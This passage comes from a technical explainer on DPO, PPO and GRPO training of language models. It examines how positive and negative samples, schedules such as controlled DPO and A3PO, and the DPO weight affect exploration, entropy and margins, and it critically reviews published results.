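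At $\lambda = 1$, training is entirely negative, and the loss has the same form as negative preference optimisation, a method for making models unlearn unwanted text. Unlike plain negative learning, this loss puts less weight on the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. However, nothing makes the preferred response more likely, and the side effects of lowering the rejected response no longer cancel where the two responses share the preceding text.

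Wang and colleagues also compare controlled DPO with DPO in theory, using a simpler objective that keeps positive learning at full strength and multiplies negative learning by a constant. Their analysis supports the idea that weaker negative learning moves probability away from rejected responses less strongly, but it doesn't cover the schedule used in the experiments.

RC-DPO, a method in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026), computes the log-probabilities and loss as usual, then multiplies the preferred response's gradient by $\alpha_t$ and the rejected response's gradient by $1/\alpha_t$. With $\alpha_t = 2$, the model gets twice the usual push toward the preferred response and half the usual push away from the rejected one. At any given checkpoint, this changes the balance but leaves the DPO weight the same as in ordinary DPO, whereas controlled DPO changes both. Over a whole run,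 RC-DPO still affects the weight indirectly, because a different balance leads to different margins.

Wang and colleagues tried several schedules for controlled DPO on each model. The win rate improved only a little in the first stage, which used positive learning alone, and rose further as negative learning came in. Performance usually fell near or after $t_2$, when negative learning had taken over. This is their most direct evidence about negative-only training in DPO, which tends to undo some of the gains when it follows mixed training.

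Results don't simply get worse with more time on negative learning alone. On Pythia-2.8B, the three schedules ran from step 2,500 to 5,500, from 2,500 to 6,500 and from 3,000 to 8,000. The first reached negative-only training soonest, but the paper singles out the second and third for a notable decline.

To compare finished models, Wang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a language model acts as judge. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred a model's answer to that of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone:

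| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7% | 72.1% | 67.1% |
| Controlled DPO | 79.9% | 87.9% | 78.3% |
| Difference (points) | 3.2 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

These are averages over three runs with different random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.25 points or less. The standard deviations measure variation between seeds, but not the uncertainty from using a limited set of prompts. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 77% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference between the two methods is somewhat more certain than this implies, because both answered the same prompts. The gain on Pythia is still small enough to treat with caution, but the gains on the other two models are far too large to come from chance in the choice of prompts.

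The schedules were chosen on held-out UltraFeedback data, so AlpacaEval had no influence on the choice. Wang and colleagues state that DPO and controlled DPO had equal tuning budgets, and also that the baselines ran under their standard configurations. If DPO used one fixed setting while controlled DPO used the best of several schedules, the comparison would favour controlled DPO. A DPO baseline with $\beta = 0.05$ is especially relevant because controlled DPO halves $\beta$ in the middle of its schedule.

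The learning rate may also have contributed. Qwen and Llama, which gained the most, trained at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $1 \times 10^{-5}$, much higher than Pythia's $5 \times 10^{-7}$. High rates make ordinary DPO more likely to overshoot, and controlled DPO applies a weaker combined push for much of the run. Some of the gain could therefore come from using a weaker push at a high learning rate. Reversing the order of the two parts would help show how much the order matters.

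The paper's win rates don't correct for answer length either. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled score. DPO can make a model's answers considerably longer, as Guo and colleagues found with Pythia-6.9B. Positive and negative learning could affect length differently, so a schedule that shifts between them might raise the win rate partly by making answers longer. The limit of 512 tokens per answer reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

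## Why negative samples keep a model exploring in PPO and GRPO

In DPO, the dataset supplies the responses that training makes more likely. PPO and GRPO can reinforce a good response only after the model has produced it, so a model that settles early on a few kinds of answer may never come across better ones. Several groups of researchers credit negative learning with preventing this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

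1. The model mostly samples responses to which it already gives a high probability.
2. When some of these turn out to be bad, negative learning lowers their probability.
3. The lost probability goes to the alternatives, in proportion to how likely each one already was.
4. The model's choices therefore stay varied, and entropy falls more slowly than it would with positive learning alone.
5. Because the model keeps sampling varied responses, it can still find better ones.

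The second step just describes negative learning. The others are partly right, and each needs a correction or a condition.

### Which tokens lose probability

A model that samples from its own distribution mostly picks likely tokens. With the probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 used earlier for tokens A to D, it picks A or B nine times in ten. But if every token in a 1,000-token answer came from this distribution, about 20 of them would be D, which has a probability of only 2%. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative advantage, so it also lowers the probabilities of these unlikely tokens and of all the tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake.

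The effect of a negative step on entropy depends on which token it pushes down. For a small step of size $\eta$, entropy changes by $+0.14\eta$ if the token is A, $-0.20\eta$ if it is B, $-0.25\eta$ if it is C and $-0.18\eta$ if it is D. Only pushing down the most likely token raises entropy. Weighted by how often the model samples each token, the four effects sum to zero, for the same reason that a baseline makes no difference on average. If mistakes were equally common among likely and unlikely tokens, negative learning would therefore leave entropy unchanged on average, to first order. The fourth step of the argument depends on confident mistakes being especially common, or on some other mechanism.

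Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained models on maths problems with automatically checked answers. In correct or wrong answers, they selected the most likely or least likely 20% of tokens and multiplied those tokens' advantages by 5 or by 0.2. The table shows the effect of giving each group more weight, alongside the one-step results for the four-token example, which starts with an entropy of 0.95.

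| Tokens with more weight | Effect on entropy in training | Entropy after one step in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in correct answers | falls faster | 0.77 (A up) |
| Unlikely tokens in correct answers | rises | 1.16 (D up) |
| Likely tokens in wrong answers | rises | 1.03 (A down) |
| Unlikely tokens in wrong answers | falls | 0.79 (D down) |

All four directions match. When acting on unlikely tokens, positive learning can therefore preserve variety and negative learning can destroy it. The usual claim that negative learning preserves variety applies only to confident mistakes, the first kind in the argument.

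### Where the probability goes

The third step is accurate for logits but not for probabilities. Pushing A down raises B's logit by 0.30 and C's by 0.08, in proportion to their probabilities. B's probability goes from 3.75 to about 4.7 times C's, whereas sharing A's lost probability in proportion would have kept that ratio unchanged. The distribution as a whole gets flatter, but the gap between the leading alternative and the rest widens.

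*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents this reliance on the model's existing preferences as an advantage over an entropy bonus, the other common way to keep a model's choices varied. An entropy bonus lowers the logits of tokens that are more likely than average and raises the others, whether or not they make sense. In the four-token example, it raises C's logit more than B's, although B is nearly four times as likely as C, while a negative step on A raises B's logit nearly four times as much as C's. If the model's second choice is usually sensible, the negative step is the better way to look for alternatives.

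However, their analysis understates the danger from unlikely tokens. It uses the gradient of a token's probability, but at the first update after sampling, the objectives they trained with use the gradient of its log-probability. The first gradient equals the second multiplied by the token's probability. In their analysis, a negative step lowers A's logit by 0.24 and D's by only about 0.02, so unlikely tokens seem almost unaffected. In the training objectives, the same steps lower A's logit by 0.40 and D's by 0.98.

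On-policy sampling provides some protection, because the model rarely samples a wrong answer that has become unlikely, so training rarely lowers its probability further. In the fixed datasets that Huo and colleagues studied, the same bad example keeps being penalised at full strength however unlikely it has become. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that negative learning on a mistake stops once the model no longer makes it.

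### What endpoint probing finds

Wang and colleagues applied endpoint probing to PPO using Pythia-2.8B and UltraFeedback, the same model and data as in their main DPO experiments. The model generated one response per prompt, and a separate reward model scored it. They computed endpoint scores every 400 steps.

In PPO, positive and negative learning didn't swap roles as they did in DPO. Positive learning moved the model toward its final answers throughout training, and negative learning moved it away. The two scores nearly cancelled, so their total was slightly below zero. The gradients weren't small, and the model was still changing, but mostly in directions that made its final answers neither more nor less likely. GRPO showed the same opposition between positive and negative learning. On MATH, however, the total stayed positive, so this kind of training doesn't always produce a near-zero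 total.

Wang and colleagues interpret the opposition as exploration. In their account, positive learning draws the model toward responses that currently earn high rewards, while negative learning stops it from settling on them. The scores are consistent with this, but they don't measure whether the model tries more varied responses or finds better ones. Negative learning would also get a negative score if it were only damaging the model's good answers.

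The sampling procedure could also produce some of the opposition. In the Pythia run, the model sampled with a top-p of 0.9, so at each position it chose only among the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The endpoints came from greedy decoding. In the four-token example, top-p sampling leaves only A and B, and the model picks A two thirds of the time. Suppose the rewards are pure noise, so that half of the sampled tokens get an advantage of +1 and half get −1. If the final answer is A, positive learning scores +0.012 and negative learning scores −0.012, which sum to zero. The scores have opposite signs even though the rewards carry no information, because raising the probability of sampled tokens makes the greedy answer more likely and lowering it makes that answer less likely.

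There is some evidence against this explanation. Wang and colleagues also examined an online version of DPO and a form of distillation, and found that on-policy sampling alone doesn't produce the pattern. A cleaner test would be to shuffle the advantages among the sampled tokens before computing the scores. Any opposition that remained after the shuffle would be unrelated to which responses were good.

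GRPO's normalisation balances the total advantages of correct and wrong responses, not the number of responses in each group. If two of eight answers are correct, two responses contribute to positive learning and six to negative learning. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues wrongly suggested that GRPO's total is close to zero because the normalisation makes equal numbers of responses contribute to each. Balancing the advantages doesn't force the endpoint score to zero either, because the score also depends on how each response's gradient aligns with the endpoints, which can differ between correct and wrong responses. On MATH, for example, the total is positive.

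### Positive-only and negative-only training have the same average gradient

A more direct way to study the two parts is to train one model on its correct answers alone and another on its wrong answers alone. Zhu and colleagues did this, giving correct answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Let $P$ be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. By their definitions, the two losses are

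$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{positive}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -P, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{negative}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 1 - P$$

The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. At any given point in training, raising the probability of correct answers therefore changes the model in the same way, on average, as lowering the probability of wrong ones. The two methods differ only in their baseline, which is −1 when only correct answers have weight and +1 when only wrong ones do.

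This is a problem for any explanation of negative learning that, like the third and fourth steps of the argument, considers only how one step changes one distribution. Averaged over the samples the model would draw, positive-only and negative-only steps change every logit by the same amount. If the two methods produce different models, the cause must be something the average leaves out. Candidates include the division by response length, AdamW's rescaling, and the clipping, which caps the weight in positive learning but not in negative learning. The most interesting is sampling noise, since the model typically writes only eight answers to each problem.

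Suppose a problem has two correct answers, A and B, each with a probability of 30%, and two wrong ones, C and D, each with 20%. If the model samples A, a positive step of size 1 raises A to 52% and cuts B to 19%, although B is also correct. If it samples B, the reverse happens. If it samples C, a negative step raises A and B to 35% each, while C falls to 8% and D rises to 21%.

Random sampling therefore shifts probability among correct answers in positive-only training and among wrong answers in negative-only training. Shifts among correct answers harm exploration more, because once correct answer A has nearly all the probability, the model rarely samples correct answer B and so rarely gets the update that would restore it. This can happen even on a problem that the model always solves, because positive-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct answer is sampled, even though accuracy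 can't improve. Negative-only training makes no further change on such a problem.

Negative-only training has the opposite weakness. On problems the model never solves, it keeps lowering the probability of whatever the model writes, with no correct answer to benefit. Standard GRPO avoids both kinds of wasted update because when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are zero.

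### Training on one kind of answer

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight sampled answers per problem. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and estimated pass@k for values of $k$ from 1 to 256. They used AIME 2025, a competition for strong secondary-school students, as a harder test. The last row of the table shows a mixed method, discussed below.

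| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Negative-only training raised MATH pass@1 by 12.5 points without ever reinforcing a correct answer. This is less surprising given that lowering the probability of wrong answers has the same average gradient as raising the probability of correct ones. The change in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, is more informative. Positive-only training lowered it by 5.7 points, or about 285 of the 5,000 test problems, while negative-only training did not lower it.

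The AIME results are much weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap between positive-only and negative-only training at pass@256 is three problems. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, negative-only training stayed at the base model's 100% while positive-only training fell to 92.5%, also a difference of three problems.

Entropy on held-out problems changed as expected from this argument. It dropped quickly with positive-only training, stayed close to the base model's level with negative-only training, and fell to intermediate levels with PPO and GRPO. With positive-only training, the model also got all eight sampled answers right on more problems, and further positive-only training would keep adding noise on those problems.

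On MATH, the model trained only on negative samples has the same pass@256 as the base model, so the training didn't obviously make it capable of anything new. The training is better described as improving reliability while preserving variety. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe it as refining what the model already knows.

Their second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can write long reasoning before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer without it. They trained and tested the model in non-thinking mode to see which methods would bring out abilities it was known to have. On MATH, pass@1 rose to 94.0% with negative-only training and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the original model's 94.5% in thinking mode. Positive-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The model's ordinary answers in non-thinking mode were its most likely ones, and reinforcing the correct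 ones among them did not shift it towards a better approach.

Both models come from the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also found that performance declines noticeably if negative-only training continues for hundreds of steps.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, using a larger collection of maths problems. For the combined method they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops the KL penalty and lets probabilities rise further before clipping applies. The results depended heavily on the starting model:

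| Starting model | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved, but less than with both | improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | learned to guess answers without reasoning | reward fluctuated, and output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | got worse | got worse |

Negative learning alone helped only the first model, which Zhu and colleagues also used, and even then its pass@32 was about the same as DAPO's. Learning from both correct and wrong answers improved all three models.

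Entropy again fell rapidly with positive-only training and stayed higher with negative-only training. In the main runs on the DeepSeek model, positive-only training also made answers shorter, while negative-only training made them longer. Longer answers give a model more room to check its work and change course, so some of the apparent benefit of negative learning could come from length. On the same model, negative-only training earned less reward than positive-only training on the training problems but scored higher on new ones, which suggests that it overfits less.

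Tang and colleagues also looked for exploration in the text itself by measuring what share of the short word sequences in the model's answers had never appeared in its earlier answers. The share was highest with negative-only training, lower with DAPO and lowest with positive-only training. This is the most direct measure of exploration in these studies, but it can't distinguish a new line of reasoning from garbled text, which is also full of new sequences.

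The fifth step of the argument may have a limit, which would explain the garbled output on Qwen3-8B-Base. Moving probability away from favoured responses helps only while the alternatives are good. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to negative learning repeatedly shifting probability from likely tokens to others, until irrelevant tokens start to appear. Positive learning counteracts this by moving probability back to specific responses.

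### What happens to responses the model didn't sample

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, argue that this balance itself limits exploration. Their analysis treats the model as if it chose among whole responses with a single softmax. Multiplying each sampled response's softmax gradient by its advantage $A_i$ and adding up over the group gives the change in the logit $h_b$ of any response $b$:

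$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,\big[\,A_b - C\,\pi_b\,\big], \qquad C = \sum_{i\ \text{sampled}} A_i$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the probability of $b$, and $A_b$ counts as zero if the model didn't sample $b$. An unsampled response's logit changes by $-\eta C \pi_b$. It rises if $C$ is negative, falls if $C$ is positive, and stays the same if $C$ is zero, as in GRPO. Yu and colleagues conclude that GRPO doesn't directly push the model toward correct answers it hasn't yet sampled.

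An unchanged logit doesn't mean an unchanged probability, because the softmax divides by a total that includes the sampled responses. Take the four-part distribution again, this time with A to D as whole responses, and suppose the model samples A and B. One is correct and the other wrong, so their advantages are +1 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, the unsampled responses C and D change as follows:

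- If A is the wrong one, C and D each become 2.6% likelier than they were.
- If A is the correct one, C and D each become 3.3% less likely.

For small steps, unsampled responses gain probability when the sum of $\pi_i A_i$ over the sampled responses is negative, meaning that the wrong responses hold more probability than the correct ones after weighting by the size of their advantages. GRPO can therefore make new answers more likely on problems where the model is confidently wrong, but it makes them less likely on problems where the model is already mostly right. When C and D gain probability this way, their odds relative to each other stay the same, so here the probability lost by the sampled responses is shared in proportion to what C and D already had.

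The formula also applies less directly to real language models than it seems to. An unsampled answer's logit changes in proportion to its probability, which is minuscule for any long answer, so a negative $C$ barely changes it. Negative learning can affect such answers appreciably only through the tokens and parameters they share with sampled ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that shared parameters change the probabilities of unsampled answers, but point out that these changes contain no information about whether those particular answers are correct.

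A group's advantages sum to zero, but this balance mostly disappears at the level of individual tokens. The eight answers to a problem start from the same prompt but soon diverge, and after that each answer is usually the only sample with its exact preceding text. The update at such a position is therefore a single positive or negative step. If the answer was wrong, this step raises the logits of all the other tokens the model might have written there.

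### Correct answers can lose probability

Sharing parameters can also work against exploration. The gradient analysis that Yuan and colleagues developed for DPO pairs extends to a GRPO group. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, and ignore clipping and the division by length. Because the positive and negative advantages have equal totals, a small step changes the log-probability of a correct response $i$ by an amount proportional to

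$$\underset{j\ \text{correct}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;(g_i \cdot g_j)\;-\;\underset{j\ \text{wrong}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;(g_i \cdot g_j)$$

where the first mean includes the response itself. If the response's gradient lines up better with the wrong answers, on average, than with the correct ones, the response becomes less likely despite its positive advantage.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, and the first uses an unusual method. Its gradient has an inner product of 10 with itself and 2 with the gradient of the other correct answer, so the mean over correct answers is 6. If all six wrong answers start the same way but then go wrong, the inner products of their gradients with it might average 7. The difference is −1, so the unusual correct answer loses probability. Rare correct answers that resemble common mistakes are most at risk, and these are the answers that exploration is supposed to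 find.

Negative learning can also make the samples less on-policy. Reasoning models usually generate answers with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widens this gap, and that giving those answers larger advantages widens it further. They link the growing gap to training instability and collapse. The argument for negative learning assumes that training corrects the model's current behaviour, and this becomes less true as the gap grows.

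### Turning negative learning up or down

If positive learning reduces variety and negative learning alone is unstable, a mixture that favours negative learning should do better than either. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Weighted-REINFORCE. REINFORCE, the basic method from which PPO descends, multiplies each response's gradient by its reward. The weighted version also multiplies the positive part by 0.1 and leaves the negative part unchanged. It matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH while staying within 0.2 points of the base model at pass@256, and it had the best pass@256 on AIME 2025 (see the results table above). It also avoided the decline seen when negative-only training ran too long, so a small amount of positive learning was enough to keep training stable.

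Yu and colleagues made a similar change to GRPO, dividing the advantages of correct answers by 10 in one run and multiplying them by 10 in another. When two of eight answers are correct, dividing by 10 changes the sum of advantages from zero to about −3.1. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dividing by 10 gave a higher pass@k than ordinary GRPO on MATH, AMC23 and AIME 2025, and roughly matched the base model at pass@256. Entropy kept rising during training. Multiplying by 10 made entropy collapse and lowered pass@k on MATH and AIME 2025 when $k$ was above 16.

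They also ran a control in which they raised entropy without changing the balance of advantages. This made performance worse and the output repetitive. Higher entropy alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, which supports the claim that *where* the probability goes matters. But the version that favoured negative learning could become unstable late in training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to confidently wrong answers displacing correct ones, and their own method adjusts the balance as training proceeds.

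Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the advantages of either correct or wrong answers multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5. Training behaved similarly whenever the ratio between the two was the same, so doubling the positive advantages had much the same effect as halving the negative ones. More weight on wrong answers led to higher entropy, longer answers and slower growth in reward. The best validation results came when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones, a much milder imbalance than the factor of ten in the other two studies.

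Their own method, A3PO, starts by doubling the advantages of the likeliest 20% of tokens in wrong answers and the least likely 20% in correct answers, which are the two groups that raised entropy in their earlier trials. The extra weight shrinks steadily and disappears after 200 steps. These are average scores on five tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Starting model | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
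|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.3 | 37.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.1 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

Tang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same five tests, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by only about one point on all three models, including the two where negative-only training failed.

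A3PO puts extra weight on reinforcing unlikely tokens in correct answers and on suppressing likely tokens in wrong ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method averaged 53.2% on the three mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% for DAPO. Removing either extra weight lowered the average to 50.8%, so the two were equally useful. Exploration in this setting therefore doesn't depend on negative learning in particular.

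Wang and colleagues moved the balance in the other direction. Their hybrid PPO, from the first version of the paper, multiplies the negative part of the PPO loss by

$$\lambda = 1 + \max\Big(\min\Big(\sin\frac{\pi t}{t_3},\, 0\Big),\, -\tau\Big)$$

where $t$ is the training step. Negative learning has its full strength for $t_3$ steps, then is weaker by up to a fraction $\tau$ for the next $t_3$, and so on. The resulting models won slightly more comparisons against the fine-tuned model they started from:

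| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Hybrid PPO | 56.9% | 61.2% | 57.0% |

Large reductions, such as $\tau = 0.5$, hurt performance because the model could quickly overfit to responses that happened to earn high rewards early on. Performance also fell when the weaker phases lasted 400 steps. These results support the idea that negative learning restrains positive learning in PPO.

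The gains are harder to attribute to the schedule. The three settings illustrated for Qwen all used $\tau = 0.01$, which reduces the average strength of negative learning by less than half a percent. So small a change is unlikely to explain a gain of four points. Wang and colleagues used the best-performing settings for each method, and hybrid PPO had two more settings to tune, so part of the difference may come from having more configurations to choose from. On the other two models, the gains are smaller than the uncertainty from using only 805 test prompts.

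In the later version of the paper, controlled PPO and controlled GRPO also scale the negative part on a schedule, and Wang and colleagues report that adjusting the balance was useful in the settings they tried. (In the first version, "controlled PPO" was the name of a different method, which scaled tokens by the size of their advantage.)

These studies disagree on which way to shift the balance between positive and negative samples, but they also measure different things. Zhu, Yu and their colleagues emphasise whether a model can solve a problem within many attempts, which rewards variety. Wang and colleagues compare single answers produced by greedy decoding, which doesn't measure whether the model could also produce good alternatives. The tasks differ as well. In maths, the sign of the advantage shows whether an answer is right or wrong. In conversation, a negative advantage means only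 that a response or token did worse than expected, so pushing it down may suppress a good one.

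## How the DPO weight fades as a pair is learned

In PPO and GRPO, the strength of a push depends mostly on the advantage, which is recomputed from each round of samples. DPO has no advantage term. It scales the push on each pair by the DPO weight $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin the model has already reached on that pair.

The sigmoid here is a probability. If the implicit rewards are put into the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(\beta m)$ is the chance of the verdict in the dataset and $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the chance of the opposite one. The weight is $\beta$ times the second of these. With $\beta = 0.1$:

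| Margin | Chance of the opposite verdict | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 95% | 0.095 |
| −10 | 73% | 0.073 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.050 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.027 |
| 30 | 4.7% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.0007 |

The weight falls along an S-curve as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, it stays near 0.1 for badly misranked pairs, falls fastest at a margin of zero, and then decays almost exponentially, halving with about every 7 further points of margin. It never reaches zero, and it never exceeds $\beta$, so even a badly misranked pair, which may just be mislabelled, gets at most twice its starting weight.

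### One pair trained alone

The simplest case is a single pair trained by plain gradient descent. Each step raises the margin by about $\eta w \|\nabla_\theta m\|^2$. Suppose the gradient's length stays fixed, and let $s$ be the number of steps multiplied by $\eta\|\nabla_\theta m\|^2$. The margin then follows

$$\frac{dm}{ds} = \frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta m}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m + \frac{e^{\beta m} - 1}{\beta} = \beta s$$

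Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives this solution. If the weight were a constant $c$, the answer would be $m = cs$, a straight line. To compare the two, let one unit of training be the time in which a constant weight of 0.05 adds 10 to the margin:

| Margin reached with the DPO weight | Training time (units) | Margin with a constant weight after the same time |
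|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 42 |
| 30 | 11 | 110 |
| 40 | 29 | 288 |
| 50 | 76 | 762 |

At first the two hardly differ. Later the exponential term dominates and the margin is close to $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 s)$, so doubling the training time adds only about 7 to it. The DPO weight slows learning drastically but doesn't stop it. A margin of 50 is already extreme, because it means the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have risen by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

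In real training, unlike in this model, other pairs also move the margin and the gradient's length changes. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, a rough measure of that length rose from about 260 to 360 during the first pass through the data. The formula squares the length, so this increase alone would nearly double the speed at a given weight.

### Where training effectively stops

A margin that grows logarithmically has no end point, but a training run does. Kruzhilov handles this with a tolerance $\tau$, below which updates to a pair are too weak to matter. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives the margin at which learning effectively halts:

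$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.005$, this is $10 \log 19$, or about 29. The tolerance reflects features of the training run rather than the loss, such as noise from small batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. A longer run would have a smaller tolerance. Cutting $\tau$ to a tenth moves the halting point only from 29 to 53, and in the one-pair model the extra distance takes about ten times as much training.

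The formula also makes clear that $\beta$ does two jobs. It multiplies the weight, which sets the scale of every update, and it appears inside the sigmoid, where it sets how soon the weight fades. With $\tau$ held at 0.005:

| $\beta$ | Starting weight | Margin at which the weight has halved | Margin at which learning halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 110 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 55 | 55 |
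| 0.05 | 0.025 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 11 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 2.2 | 9 |

From the bottom row upwards, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further, as is usually understood, except at $\beta = 0.01$. There the weight would fade very late, but it starts so small that the model never begins to learn the pair. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone, and it covers every $\beta$ up to $2\tau$. The halting margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$.

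He tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning-rate schedule. On held-out pairs, the average margin rose from 16 at $\beta = 0.0005$ to 152 at 0.0025, then fell to 75 at 0.01 and 12 at 0.3. The KL divergence from the reference model rose and fell in the same way. These results match the predicted hump, at least for this optimiser.

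The heights fit the formula much less well. For $\beta = 0.0025$, the formula predicts a halt at a margin of 429, nearly three times the measured average, but at least 5% of the held-out pairs had margins of about 700 or more. A single tolerance can't describe every pair, because pairs with larger gradients move further for the same weight and training on one pair also changes the margins of others. Kruzhilov estimated $\tau$ from the same runs he compared with the formula, so the match in shape is a consistency check and not an independent test.

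Most DPO runs use AdamW, which rescales each step and so cancels any factor common to all the gradients. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation is almost complete for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. His AdamW runs stalled only at far smaller values of $\beta$, around $10^{-6}$.

The same arithmetic suggests that AdamW also undoes part of the fading during a run. If every pair's weight gradually halves, the gradients halve too, and the optimiser restores most of the step size. It can't restore the balance between pairs, so a pair at a margin of 30 still counts for about a tenth as much as one at zero. The logarithm in the one-pair model therefore applies to plain gradient descent. In a typical AdamW run, the weight probably acts more by shifting the updates from learned pairs to unlearned ones than by shrinking the steps.

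Changing $\beta$ also alters that allocation. Differentiating the weight with respect to $\beta$ shows that a slightly larger $\beta$ raises the weight on pairs with $\beta m$ below about 1.28 and lowers it on the rest. At $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is a margin of about 13. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The paper calls the effect filtering, because a large $\beta$ nearly removes well-separated pairs from training. At a gap of 0.5 in SimPO's units, raising $\beta$ from 5 to 10 cuts the weight from 0.38 to 0.07.

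They use this to explain an earlier result on DPO. On pairs with a small gap between the responses, $\beta = 0.1$ gave a win rate of 43% and $\beta = 0.5$ gave 33%. On pairs with a large gap, the figures were 7% and 31%. The explanation is plausible, but changing $\beta$ also changes how strongly DPO pushes on misranked pairs, so filtering may explain only part of the result.

DPO losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable, because the loss depends only on the product $\beta m$. A margin of 100 with $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 50 with $\beta = 0.02$ both give a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback with these values of $\beta$, halving the learning rate for the larger $\beta$. After six epochs their validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522, but the model with $\beta = 0.01$ had nearly three times the KL divergence from the reference. Its length-controlled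 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 49%, against 62% for the other model.

To fix this, Kruzhilov divides the loss by $\beta$. The weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for any $\beta$, and the learning rate alone sets the scale. The minimum of the loss does not move. With plain gradient descent, this is the same as rescaling the learning rate. In a comparison over eight random seeds, he found no significant difference in the quality of the final models.

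### When judges disagree

So far every verdict on the pair has pointed the same way. Suppose instead that many people judge the pair and 75% prefer response A. Let $m$ be the margin of A over B. Three quarters of the labels push it up with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, and one quarter push it down with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\beta m)$, because for those labels B is the preferred response. The average push is

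$$0.75\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) - 0.25\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m) = \beta\,\big[0.75 - \sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

The average gradient with respect to the margin is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.75$, or $m = (\log 3)/\beta$, which is about 11 when $\beta = 0.1$. At that margin each majority label has a weight of 0.025 and each minority label a weight of 0.075. These balance because there are three times as many majority labels. If the margin overshoots to 20, the minority labels have more total weight, and the average gradient reduces the margin with a strength of 0.013.

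With a constant weight there is no such balance. The majority pushes three times as hard as the minority at every margin, so the margin keeps growing, at half the speed it would have if everyone agreed. The model learns which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. With the DPO weight, the margin settles at 4 for a 60% majority, 11 for 75% and 22 for 90%. In this setting, the DPO weight slows learning and also makes the final margin a measure of how strong the preference is.

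When each pair has only one preference label, as is usual, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. The loss treats a pair where 55% of people would prefer one response the same way as a pair where 99% would.

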